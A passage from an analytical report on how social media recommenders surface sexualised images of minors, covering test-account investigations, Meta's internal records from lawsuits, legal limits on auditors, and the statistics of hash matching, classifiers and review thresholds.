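| They were not aimed at Australian users | Dozens of the first 53 were; 120 of the full set ran in Australia |
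| People can report any advertisement | TTP reported 129; Meta judged that 73 broke no rule and had already removed the other 56 |

TTP has an interest in making Meta look bad, so outside confirmation of its work matters. In *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a letter to Meta, San Francisco's City Attorney states that his office independently reviewed many of the advertisements and confirmed that apparent CSAM had passed Meta's review (Chiu, 2026). Meta did not comment on the September findings, but it removed the remaining 149 advertisements from the archive within hours of receiving those findings.

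### What a test account can show

One sighting is enough to prove that a recommender can show a sexualised image of a minor. If the record is genuine, a larger sample adds nothing to that conclusion. Working out how often it happens is a different problem, and none of these investigations had a design that could solve it:

| Investigation | Starting point | Comparison | Evidence of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
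| Berkman Klein researchers, YouTube | Sexual videos of adults | None | Only along the program's own route |
| Thiel and colleagues, Instagram and Twitter | A newspaper's tip | Two platforms, loosely matched | None |
| The Wall Street Journal, Reels | Accounts interested only in children | The same accounts before and after a change | None |
| Maldita.es, TikTok | A new account trained for 35 days | None | None |
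| Denkinson, TikTok | A reporter's ordinary scrolling | None | None |
| Tech Transparency Project, Meta | An archive of advertisements | Not needed | Reach in the EU and Britain |

A few test accounts are far from able to check Meta's figure of one in 10,000. If the true rate of violating videos is p and each video is an independent draw, the chance of watching n videos without seeing a violating one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. So an account that watches 3,000 clean videos can rule out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, it would have to watch 30,000 clean videos. At 20 seconds each, that would take almost seven days without a break, and the result would apply only to users who behave like that account.

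Meta's complaint about a manufactured experience concerns seeding, which means giving a test account a particular interest before recording what it is shown. The complaint is right about frequency, since the Maldita.es test doesn't show that an ordinary TikTok feed fills up with sellers of CSAM after 35 days. But an adult who seeks such images also trains the system, probably for much longer than 35 days, so a seeded account is representative of what he is offered. TikTok also had those 35 days to detect the same signals and stop responding to them.

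Seeding makes it hard to tell how much the recommender contributed. In the test account's first relevant search, two of the ten accounts TikTok returned were selling CSAM. The team later exchanged private messages with dozens of sellers. Someone who searches for, follows and writes to sellers for five weeks would find many of them even if the app recommended nothing. The strongest evidence against TikTok's recommender is therefore what the test account received without asking, especially follows from sellers.

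A control account would help if it took the same number of actions on the same days but showed an interest in something unrelated, such as chess. If that account also received sexualised images of minors, the platform would be exposing ordinary users to them. If it did not, the team could run copies of the trained account with personalisation switched off, as in the TikTok method described earlier, to test how much the recommender had contributed beyond the team's own searches.

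Adding test accounts could distort the results. Two shared viewers can be enough to link videos with tiny audiences, so an investigator who shows the same obscure videos to several accounts could create the link she is looking for, and also help spread the videos. Maldita.es ran little risk of this because its videos averaged 40,000 views, but the risk would be serious for a study of borderline images with tiny audiences.

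The published cases also leave out tests that found nothing, because a newspaper that spends a week scrolling without finding such images has no story. This selection effect does little to weaken the evidence that the failure exists, but it makes the number of articles a poor basis for estimating how often it happens.

### A controlled comparison

Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, a study in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, show what a control adds. They wanted to know whether platforms protect younger users, so they set up accounts with stated ages of 13 and 18 and treated them identically. Some only scrolled. Others also ran searches, first for neutral words and then for slightly risky ones. There were 20 accounts, two for each combination of age, platform and behaviour, and each watched 300 videos for about 20 seconds apiece. The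 share of harmful videos was:

| Platform and behaviour | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, scrolling | 7.83% | 5.67% |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% |
| YouTube, scrolling | 15.00% | 8.17% |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.00% | 8.33% |
| Instagram, scrolling | 14.17% | 8.17% |

The study measured harmful videos in general, such as hate speech, dangerous challenges and mature themes, and most of what it found was mild. It excluded CSAM from its categories and encountered none. A category for other content that sexualises or endangers minors made up at most about 1.5% of the videos in any row. The results therefore do not estimate how often adults see sexualised images of minors.

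Still, the older accounts are a useful control, because the finding that 15% of the videos on YouTube were harmful doesn't by itself show whether YouTube treats children differently from adults. Surprisingly, the younger accounts mostly fared worse than the older ones.

That result is uncertain because each cell contains only two accounts, and one odd account can move the figure a long way. The videos are also not independent, since what an account watches affects what it sees next. The percentages correspond to 600 videos in each cell, so the YouTube scrolling figures are 90 harmful videos against 49, and TikTok's are 47 against 34. If the videos were independent, the YouTube gap would be about 3.7 standard errors, far too large to blame on chance, while the TikTok gap would be only about 1.5, which chance could easily produce.

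On YouTube, the accounts in the study's search group scrolled through 100 videos before searching for anything, so until then they behaved exactly like the scrolling group. For the 13-year-old accounts, 7% of those first videos were harmful, the same as for the 18-year-olds. The 13-year-old accounts in the scrolling group saw 15% over 300 videos. Accounts with the same age and behaviour therefore differed by about as much as the two ages did. The longer session might explain part of the gap, but a difference this large is a good reason to want ten or twenty accounts per condition instead of two.

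The labelling procedure could also correct false alarms but not misses, because a second person checked a video only if the first had marked it as harmful. Eltaher and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small, and they cite research which found that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly. The same warning applies to every test account in this section, so a result from November 2026 may not hold for TikTok at a later date.

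### What the law allows an auditor to do

Investigators may commit a crime if they save child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hire people to label it or publish it as data, though they can do all of this when studying recommendations of, say, diet videos. Under US federal law, it is a crime to knowingly receive or possess CSAM, or to access it with intent to view it, with no general exception for research or journalism. A person charged with possession has a narrow defence if they held fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. In England and Wales, a defendant can plead a legitimate reason for possession, but a court decides afterwards whether the research qualifies. A member of the public who searches for such images to report them therefore takes a serious legal risk.

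Professional investigators work around this with lawyers and software. AntiToxin had lawyers supervise its Bing searches and worked with the Israeli authorities. The Stanford team collected mainly account details and follower lists. On Twitter, where explicit images are allowed, its software checked each picture with PhotoDNA and other analysis tools, then discarded it, so nobody had to view or store the images. Maldita.es gave its evidence to prosecutors, and TTP reported its advertisements to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports.

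These precautions limit what investigators can find out. Investigators who rely on hash matching miss new abuse images and most AI-generated ones. Once software discards an image, no other researcher can check how the first one classified it. Readers usually have to rely on blurred screenshots and on whichever authority received the originals. A large controlled experiment, with dozens of trained accounts running for weeks, would expose investigators to far more illegal material than a single account does, which may be why nobody has published one.

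Differences between national laws suggest that borderline images are easier to study lawfully in many places, but they are difficult to judge. Two careful people can disagree about whether a collection of gymnastics videos is sexualised, so a study needs to publish how often its labellers disagreed.

Limited access to data also hinders outside investigations. After the Stanford study, Twitter cut off the data feed the researchers relied on, so they could no longer check whether the fix was still working. Stamos pointed out that a university with lawyers has to follow a platform's terms of service, even though people who trade CSAM ignore them. Automated collection often breaks those terms even when everything it collects is lawful.

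### Why the platforms' own figures are needed

Only the platform has a record of every view. From it, a company can calculate prevalence:

prevalence = views of violating posts ÷ all views

That takes a lot of work even for the company itself. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, a company needs around 100 violating views in its sample to estimate it to within about 20%, and a purely random sample would need a million views to include that many. Companies can reduce the work by using classifiers to select more of the likely violations for review, then adjusting the estimate to correct for the oversampling. Violations that both the classifiers and the reviewers miss will still make the published figure too low.

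Even an accurate average can hide a serious failure if it is concentrated among a few users. If a platform has 1 million users who each see 100 posts a day, it has 100 million daily views. If 100 of those users want sexualised images of minors and the recommender fills half of their feeds with them, 5,000 views a day are violating, or 1 in 20,000. The company could truthfully report a prevalence below 1 in 10,000 while its recommender kept supplying the images to the people who wanted them. Meta's figure and the Journal's test of Reels can therefore both be correct.

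An outsider would therefore need the figure split between accounts like those 100 and all other accounts. It would also help to know how many people saw the images, and what share of the views came from recommendations rather than searches or accounts that people already followed. A company can calculate all of this from records it already keeps. Test accounts can't supply these numbers, though they can show where to look.

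A company's own figures also need checking. When TTP first compiled its list, Meta had already removed 183 of the 332 advertisements. In 113 of those cases, about 62%, the public notice cited adult nudity or another general violation and did not mention children. Meta corrected the notices after TTP pointed them out. If Meta's internal statistics rely on the same labels, they will undercount CSAM. Only a body with legal authority to handle the images can check this, by drawing its own sample and counting again.

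## What do Meta's internal records show?

Meta's staff measured some of what outside investigators could not, and several American lawsuits have made part of that work public. In 2019 the company examined whom Instagram recommended to accounts it suspected of grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them). Minors made up about a quarter of those recommendations, nearly four times their share of recommendations to adults in general.

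The records come from three main sources, which are not equally trustworthy. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) is a judge's ruling against Meta, issued on 6 August 2026 after trials in which the company could call its own witnesses. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) has a similar title but contains only what the US competition regulator asked a judge to find in an antitrust case. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) is a brief by six school districts that are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Like the FTC's filing, it argues for one side, but it cites an exhibit for almost every claim.

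### Whom Instagram recommended to suspected groomers

Meta's internal tests in June 2019 found that Instagram recommended similar accounts to people who followed minors' accounts, and showed them photographs of teenagers in Explore, its page of suggested posts. The Wall Street Journal's 2023 test of Reels, which Meta dismissed as a manufactured experience, had a similar result. The two tests covered different parts of the app, since Reels did not exist when Meta ran its tests. But by 2023, Meta had known for four years that following minors' accounts could lead Instagram to recommend more of them.

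According to the same internal document, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "Groomers" were teenagers. That number means little by itself, because an app with many teenage users will recommend teenagers to everyone. A comparison with adults overall came out at the FTC's trial in 2025. According to The Star's *Instagram suggested ‘groomers’ connect with minors, US FTC says* (2025), a Bloomberg report, minors made up 27% of follow recommendations to suspected groomers and 7% of those to all adults, a ratio of 3.9. If suspected groomers had received the same mix as adults overall, about three-quarters fewer minors would have been recommended to them.

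All adults are a rough comparison group because they include eighteen-year-olds whose classmates are seventeen. A closer comparison would be adults who follow just as many minors for innocent reasons, such as youth coaches. If coaches also got 27%, the recommender was responding to whom people followed, whatever their motive. And if Meta picked its suspects partly because they followed many children, that selection explains some of the gap. Neither point changes what Instagram offered these accounts, but both affect how an engineer would fix the recommender.

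The FTC says nearly 2 million minors were recommended to suspected groomers in three months. According to the school districts' brief, 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. Each of those minors was recommended at least once, so this implies roughly 440,000 requests or more. Public records do not show how often other adults sent requests after such recommendations, so it is unclear whether 22% is unusually high.

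The brief dates these two figures to 2023, probably by mistake. The FTC attributes the 2 million to a document from July 2019, and the business news site PYMNTS links the 22% to the data shown at that trial. The date matters because Meta introduced new protections in 2021. Figures from 2023 would suggest that those protections had failed, which can't be judged from 2019 data.

### The 80% message

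In October 2020 a Meta employee wrote in an internal chat that People You May Know, Facebook's tool for suggesting friends, "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections". The New Mexico ruling quotes the message without explaining how the figure was calculated or what counted as a violation.

The figure is a share of the bad connections. To tell whether the tool was especially dangerous, we would also need its share of all connections between adults and minors. If that share is b, a connection made through the tool was 4 × (1 − b) ÷ b times as likely to be a violating one as a connection made in another way:

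| Tool's share of all adult-minor connections | Relative risk of a connection made through it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 |
| 60% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 16 |

Nobody has published b. Even in the first row, where the tool is no riskier than search or a shared group, it is still the obvious place to intervene because most of the harmful connections pass through it. Removing minors from its suggestions to unrelated adults could prevent up to 80% of those connections, though the real reduction would be smaller because some of those adults would find children by searching instead.

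Instagram's account suggestions also showed teenagers 1.4 million potential violators in a single day, according to a 2022 internal audit cited in the school districts' brief. Some of those accounts may have been wrongly flagged, but even if only one in ten belonged to someone who preyed on children, the number would be 140,000, which would still be very bad. We can't work out how often a typical teenager saw one without the total number of suggestions that day.

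The FTC quotes a 2021 Meta document estimating that about 1 in 100 American teenagers on Instagram were exposed to grooming conversations with adults every day. This estimate is easier to interpret than a raw count because it gives a share of teenagers, but it doesn't show how many of those conversations began with a recommendation.

### Could Meta have optimised for safety?

Arturo Béjar, who ran a safety engineering group at Meta until 2015 and later advised Instagram, told the New Mexico court that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that it would do this equally well for an adult interested in "little girls". He was describing how the system works, not measuring it, but the 2019 figures fit his account. The judge concluded that Meta's systems recommend children to predators, and predators to children, when they predict that this will produce engagement.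 He found that these recommended connections do the most significant harm in grooming and sexual extortion.

Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, explained that developers set the goals and the algorithm uses its data to get better at meeting them. Meta's system was getting better at showing engaging content, but it could improve at safety instead. He suggested that Meta include safety and well-being among the system's goals, ask users more often what they value, rely less on impulsive signals such as clicks, and measure results over longer periods than in its usual short experiments.

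These proposals would not all help equally with this problem. Asking users what they value would, like ranking by satisfaction, also serve adults who want to find children, so a safety goal has to count what happens to the other person. Suppose the system scored each suggestion of a child's account to an adult like this:

score = chance of a follow request − 5 × chance that the child blocks or reports the adult

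A stranger with a 22% chance of sending a request and a 10% chance of being blocked scores −0.28, so the system makes no suggestion. If the system ranked by engagement alone, he would look like an excellent match.

Meta had data for something like this. Its 2019 analysis covered 3.7 million user reports of inappropriate comments. About a third came from minors, and 54% of the minors who complained were reporting an adult. The Star reports that by 2021 Meta was using signals such as blocks by teenagers to identify suspicious adults and stop recommending teenagers to them. So at least part of what Narayanan described was practical. This approach would still miss an adult whose attention children enjoy, because they won't block him.

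According to the school districts' brief, a Meta researcher recommended in 2019 that teenagers' accounts be private by default. In August 2020 the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams supported the change. Only the growth team objected, predicting a 2.2% loss of daily teenage users over five years, and Meta did not make the change that year. Meta made accounts private by default for new users under 16 in March 2021 and for all teenagers at the end of 2024.

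The brief overstates what its figures show about contact between adults and minors. It takes an internal estimate that private accounts would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day, multiplies it by 365, and describes the total as such contact, but the estimate as quoted doesn't give the senders' ages. The dispute between the teams is better evidence, because it shows that people at Meta were considering a specific safeguard and knew roughly what they would lose by adopting it.

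### What the published reports leave out

Meta publishes Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which include estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules. The New Mexico court found that these reports do not adequately disclose the risks to young users, partly because they are hard to find. Meta's home page has no direct link to the section that holds them, and app users have to go through a menu, the help pages and the community guidelines to reach them.

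The judge also relied on Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, who testified that the reports assess Meta's performance against its own ability to detect problems. The reports therefore omit harm that Meta fails to detect. The FTC makes a related criticism of the proactive rate, the share of removed content that a company finds before any user reports it. Suppose a platform has 1,000 illegal images, of which the company finds 90, users report 10, and nobody notices the other 900. The proactive rate is 90%, but the recall, the share of all illegal images that anyone finds, is only 10%.

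Meta may not have had the most relevant figure for Instagram, the prevalence of child sexual exploitation. The FTC states that Meta began tracking prevalence on Instagram only in 2021 and still had no prevalence data for child sexual exploitation at the end of 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's 2023 figure of fewer than one in 10,000 views, though that figure may have been a one-off estimate or an upper limit.

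Even a correct rate per view can make a problem sound rarer than it is for users. If one in 10,000 views is of a violating post and violations are spread evenly, someone who sees 100 posts a day, or 700 a week, has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one violation that week (1 − 0.9999⁷⁰⁰).

Surveys give a different picture because they are based on what users say happened to them. The school districts' brief cites a 2021 Meta survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances there in the previous seven days, mostly from strangers. Survey answers can be inaccurate, and an advance is not the same as an illegal image. But many of those advances would have come in private messages, which are not included in a count of violating posts in feeds.

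### Seventeen strikes

Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified in the school districts' case that Meta applied a "17x" strike threshold to accounts involved in sex trafficking. She said Meta suspended an account only on its 17th violation for prostitution and sexual solicitation, a threshold she called very high for the industry. The brief also cites an internal document as evidence of the policy.

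Commentators quickly overstated this testimony. Storyboard18 reported that Elon Musk, who owns the rival platform X, wrote that Meta allowed 17 strikes for trafficking in child prostitution. The testimony quoted in the brief is about prostitution and solicitation in general, so it doesn't establish that someone could post CSAM 16 times and keep the account. Meta disputes the plaintiffs' account, according to AllMind's brief news summary, *Meta had 17-strikes policy for sex trafficking posts, lawsuit alleges*. Meta says it now removes accounts after one strike for the most serious exploitation, but that doesn't establish what the rule was before.

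The effect of a strike threshold also depends on recall, the share of violations Meta detects, because only detected violations count as strikes. If Meta caught half of an account's violations, the account would commit 34 on average before reaching 17 strikes. If it caught one in ten, the average would be 170. A one-strike rule would reduce these averages to 2 and 10, a large improvement, but an account could still do a lot of harm before its first strike if detection is poor.

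### Meta's defence

Meta has complained of selective quotation since New Mexico's complaint became public, when it also accused the state of cherry-picking documents (Fortune, 2024). The objection is partly fair, because a chat message can be a guess or a joke, and the 80% message became public without the calculation behind it. The objection is weaker against the 2019 figures, which come from an internal analysis that Meta shared among its executives. Meta could also have given the New Mexico judge the missing context, and he ruled against the company after hearing both sides. The school districts' evidence has not been tested in the same way. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, a federal judge refused to throw out the first district's case, but that means only that there is enough evidence for a trial.

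Meta's stronger objection is that the documents are old. Most of the figures date from 2019 to 2022, and Meta called the FTC's exhibits out of context and "years-old". It says it began restricting recommendations to suspicious adults in 2018, added the blocking signals in 2021, and launched Teen Accounts, with private profiles and strict limits on messages, in September 2024. The New Mexico judge accepted that Meta had made "significant improvements" during the lawsuit.

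Some evidence suggests that earlier changes worked less well than Meta claimed. In March 2021 Meta announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. An internal review in February 2022 found that teenagers were still getting message requests from adults they didn't follow, partly because the block did not cover senders whose age Meta couldn't predict. The school districts' brief also quotes an internal statement that Facebook was recommending minors to potentially suspicious adults, and dates the practice to at least the end of 2023. That date needs checking against the exhibit, because the brief appears to get the Instagram figures wrong. There is almost no internal evidence on whether Teen Accounts work, because the deadline for collecting documents in the school districts' case came too early.

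The New Mexico ruling can also be appealed, and the judge's order pauses Meta's five-year obligations during an appeal if the company posts a bond. An appeals court could overturn his legal conclusions without changing what the 2019 analysis found.

### Why so much of the evidence concerns Meta

Meta features prominently here partly because so many of its records have become public. A judge hearing a case brought by 29 states refused to keep documents secret merely because Meta called them confidential or proprietary (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). MLex (2026) reported that more came out when the case reached a jury in August, including documents that the states argued showed teenagers were more likely than adults to see harmful content.

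There is no public equivalent of the 27% and 7% figures for TikTok, Snapchat or YouTube, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether Instagram's recommender was unusually bad or fairly typical. Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, testified that the whole industry faces these problems. New Mexico's own representative said other companies had also contributed to harm, including Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit and Discord, and identified Snapchat as the main platform for sexual extortion.

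Meta could lose in court over the 2019 analysis only because its staff had done it. A company that never checks whom it recommends to suspected groomers has no such document to hand over, so its lawyers may prefer that it not check.

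## How do platforms detect these images and keep them out of recommendations?

Platforms check uploads mainly with hash matching, which finds copies of known illegal images, and classifiers, which can also assess new images. Both work poorly on lawful family videos that strangers have sexualised, so platforms also look at comments and account behaviour. Some also restrict what their recommenders may suggest.

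### Finding known images

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Platforms use perceptual hashes to find near-copies as well, because images that look similar produce similar hashes. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing in 2009, is a perceptual hash.

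*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives a simplified example of the technique. Software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it and divides it into 25 squares. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average, and these digits form the image's fingerprint. The first fingerprint below comes from Ofcom's photograph, and the other two are invented for comparison.

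| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 01000 01010 01110 01111 11011 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 10110 01001 11010 00101 10010 | 11 |

The platform decides how many differing bits still count as a match. If it tolerates more, it finds more copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), which concerns images of adults, Ofcom therefore expects more human review from services that match more loosely.

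Real fingerprints are much longer than 25 bits, which allow only about 34 million combinations. They need to be longer because platforms make so many comparisons. A platform that checks 100 million uploads against a list of 12 million hashes makes 1.2 quadrillion comparisons. If each had a one in a trillion chance of a false match, there would still be about 1,200.

According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025. Its staff review each file at least three times before adding it, which is sensible because a mistaken entry would reach all 78 companies. The IWF's *All-time hash data* lists 3,224,085 hashes, including 317,101 added in 2025, and people graded every one of those images and videos. The two lists may overlap, so adding them could overstate the number of known images.

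Hash matching is fast and spares moderators from seeing the same abuse repeatedly. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years. But the method finds only images that someone has already confirmed and listed, and it works only while the check is running, as Twitter's failure in 2023 showed.

About half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were repeats. They sent 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Known images are easier to detect, so new ones probably make up a larger share of what circulates than of what companies report.

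Victims can also use Take It Down, a free NCMEC service, to send participating platforms hashes of nude or sexual images of themselves from before they turned 18. NCMEC received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, covering over 273,000 images and videos.

Hash lists are a poor tool for most borderline images. A match depends only on what the picture looks like, so adding a family's beach photograph to the list would block it whether a grandmother or a stranger posted it.

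### Classifiers and age

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It gives each new image a score, and the platform acts on images that score above a threshold it chooses. Training a classifier for CSAM is unusually hard because very few organisations may lawfully hold the examples, and outsiders can rarely test the result for the same reason. Ofcom still says it has "a high degree of confidence" in tools that detect CSAM images, as Martin reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026).

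Developers can avoid some of the legal difficulty by combining two models, one trained on lawful images of adults to recognise nudity or sexual content, and another that estimates age. Their errors add up. If the first catches 95% of the relevant images and the second recognises 83% of the minors in them, together they catch about 79%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a camera system that detects children in workplaces. At one setting, for every 100 children, the system found 83 and wrongly flagged about 47 adults (83% recall, 64% precision). At a stricter setting, it found 60 and wrongly flagged about 7 adults (60% recall, 90% precision).

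Both settings score 0.72 on F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall. Choosing between them means deciding which mistakes matter more, and the paper argues that the child-protection partner should decide that instead of the developers. The figures come from only 58 hand-labelled items with small, badly lit faces, so they are a poor guide to accuracy on clear photographs.

Even experienced people struggle to judge the age of older teenagers. IWF analysts must be certain that someone is under 18 before they ask a website to remove an image, and for 16- and 17-year-olds they often depend on police information about victims officers have already identified.

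A platform can allow for this uncertainty by setting its cutoff above 18. Suppose a model's age estimates have a standard deviation of three years. It will estimate that a 17-year-old is 18 or over about 37% of the time. If the platform treats everyone who appears to be under 22 as a possible minor, it misses only about 5% of 17-year-olds, but it also treats three-quarters of 20-year-olds as possible minors. That error rate might be acceptable for deciding which videos to recommend, but it would be far too high to justify accusing a 20-year-old's boyfriend of a crime.

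### What rarity does to accuracy

Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) violate its rules. Its classifier catches 90% of the violating uploads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore catches 900 violating uploads, misses 100, and raises about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the uploads it flags are violating.

In general, if p is the share of uploads that violate the rule and f is the false-positive rate:

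precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is this small, precision depends far more on f than on recall. If the platform could reduce f to one in a million and still catch 900, it would have only 100 false alarms and a precision of 90%. Usually it can do this only by raising the bar, which lowers recall. With invented but plausible numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Bar for flagging | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
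|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.0001% | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 98% | 1% | 980 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

A target for recall alone, such as the 99% detection rate that New Mexico asked a court to require of Meta, sets no limit on false alarms, so a system that flagged every upload would meet it.

Recall is also difficult to measure, because nobody has a list of what the system missed. Violating uploads are rare, so estimating recall, like estimating prevalence, requires a very large random sample. To estimate a recall of around 90% to within five percentage points, a company needs about 140 violating uploads, and finding that many requires a random sample of about 14 million uploads.

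Published report totals don't show a company's recall, the share of CSAM on its platforms that it detects. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of the total. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million in the last quarter alone, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and more than 2 million of those concerned shared or re-shared CSAM. A company's total can rise because it detects more or because its users post more, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing its recall.

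Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. But these figures are averages over all of Meta's rules, many of which people break far more often than the rule against CSAM, so the precision for CSAM could be much lower or higher. Precision can also change suddenly. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a short time.

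For comparison, the IWF's human analysts assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610 (69%), according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The rate is this high partly because people or search tools have already picked out suspicious material, so analysts are not looking for 1 item in 100,000.

### Comments and account behaviour

A platform can improve precision by combining several weak signals. In the example, the odds that an upload is violating start at about 1 to 100,000. The classifier flags violating uploads 900 times as often as innocent ones (90% ÷ 0.1%), so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 111.

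Suppose that sexual comments are 50 times as common under violating uploads as under innocent ones. If the flagged upload has such comments, the odds that it is violating rise to about 1 to 2.2, a probability of 31%. Suppose also that the uploader has links to accounts the platform has banned for CSAM, and that such links are 20 times as common among people who post violating images as among other uploaders. The odds then rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

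This multiplication works only if the signals are independent. A swimming club's videos may trigger the classifier because the children wear swimsuits, and attract sexual comments for the same reason. Multiplying the two signals would then count the swimsuits twice and wrongly make the club look suspicious.

Sexual comments on a borderline image are evidence about the commenters and the audience the platform has recommended it to, but may not be evidence about the uploader. The platform can remove the comments, stop recommending the post to similar accounts and investigate the commenters without taking action against the family's account. NCMEC notifies platforms about sexually predatory comments and about pictures of identified victims that may fall short of the legal definition of CSAM.

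An account's behaviour across the platform can be more informative than any single post. Meta already used blocks by teenagers as a signal, and a platform can also look for adults who follow hundreds of children with whom they share no friends, school or town. With these signals, a platform can identify suspicious adults who have never uploaded anything, which it can't do with an image classifier.

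### How much suspicion is enough?

Let H be the harm from failing to act on a violating upload, C the harm from acting on an innocent one, and p the probability that the upload is violating. Acting does more good than harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose H is 1,000 and the harm from withholding one innocent video from recommendations is 1. The platform should then withhold any video with more than about a 0.1% chance of being violating. If the harm from reporting an innocent parent to the police is 5,000, the platform should report only when that chance is above about 83%. The example classifier's 0.9% precision is easily high enough to justify withholding a flagged video but far too low to justify a report or a ban.

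The formula also shows when a platform is flagging too many uploads. Moving from the middle bar to the low one in the table catches another 80 violating uploads but adds 900,000 false alarms. Each additional flag has less than a 0.01% chance of being right, which is below even the bar for withholding a recommendation. People will disagree about the values of H and C, and a company that earns money from reach has a reason to set C too high.

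False flags affect some innocent users more than others. If the false-flag rate is 0.1% per video, an account that posts 200 videos a year has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag. For a gymnastics club, the rate might be 2%, because its videos resemble those the classifier is designed to detect. A club posting the same number of videos would expect four false flags a year and have a 98% chance of at least one. If the platform limits the reach of accounts after several flags, it could hide the club almost permanently without anyone deciding that the club did something wrong.

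A wrongful report does far more damage. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a San Francisco father whose toddler had a swollen groin. He took photographs because a nurse asked for them before a video consultation, and his phone backed them up to Google. Google flagged them, closed his account and reported him. The police obtained his data with a warrant and concluded he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost his phone number and years of email and photographs.

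Google's process included human reviewers, but they didn't know that a nurse had asked for the photographs. *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, published by the Society for Computers and Law, argues that automated tools will always lack this kind of context, and that for many offences information from outside the platform can decide whether someone is guilty. That is a strong argument for giving people a real appeal before a permanent ban, but a weaker one against withholding a recommendation, since the father would not have minded much if Google had not shown his photographs to strangers.

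### Holding posts and separating accounts

The most direct safeguard in a recommender is to keep a suspicious video out of strangers' recommendations until somebody has reviewed it, while still letting followers see it. This addresses the timing problem in designs like *SocRipple*, which use a video's first viewers to decide who sees it next. Martin reported that British rules due in February 2027 would require something similar for suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm posts in children's feeds.

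Holding works only if the platform has enough reviewers. At the middle bar in the earlier table, the classifier flags about 100,900 of every 100 million uploads. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers fall behind, the platform must either keep innocent videos on hold or release videos nobody has checked.

To save work, a platform could review only the flagged videos that are about to reach a large audience. That would have caught many of the TikTok videos in the Maldita.es investigation, which averaged 40,000 views, but it would rarely catch family videos with 1,000 viewers. A better approach would also prioritise videos whose new viewers mostly watch videos of strangers' children.

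Some platforms have limited recommendations of some videos without removing them. In June 2019 YouTube said it would reduce recommendations of videos that show minors in risky situations. This lets ordinary family channels keep their audience, but it depends on a classifier detecting risk in the video itself, and that risk is often absent until strangers sexualise the video.

Platforms can also stop suggesting children's accounts to suspicious adults, and vice versa. In July 2025 Meta extended this protection to Instagram accounts that adults run but that mainly show children, such as parents' accounts for young performers. Meta said that earlier that year it had removed nearly 135,000 accounts for leaving sexualised comments on such accounts or asking them for sexual images, and another 500,000 accounts linked to them.

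Those large numbers measure Meta's actions, not whether fewer children appear in suspicious adults' recommendations. Repeating the 2019 analysis, in which minors made up 27% of the accounts recommended to suspected groomers, would be a much better test. If the share had fallen to 1%, the safeguard would clearly be working for the adults Meta suspects.

If Meta recognises 60% of the adults who prey on children and stops suggesting minors' accounts to them, the other 40% will still get those suggestions. The platform could instead stop suggesting minors' accounts to every adult without an existing connection. It would not have to judge anyone's motives, although it would need to know who is a minor. Aunts, coaches and older classmates would have to find the child's account another way, a small inconvenience for most of them. The company would grow more slowly, which is the objection Meta's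 growth team raised to private accounts in 2020.

### Blocked searches and warnings

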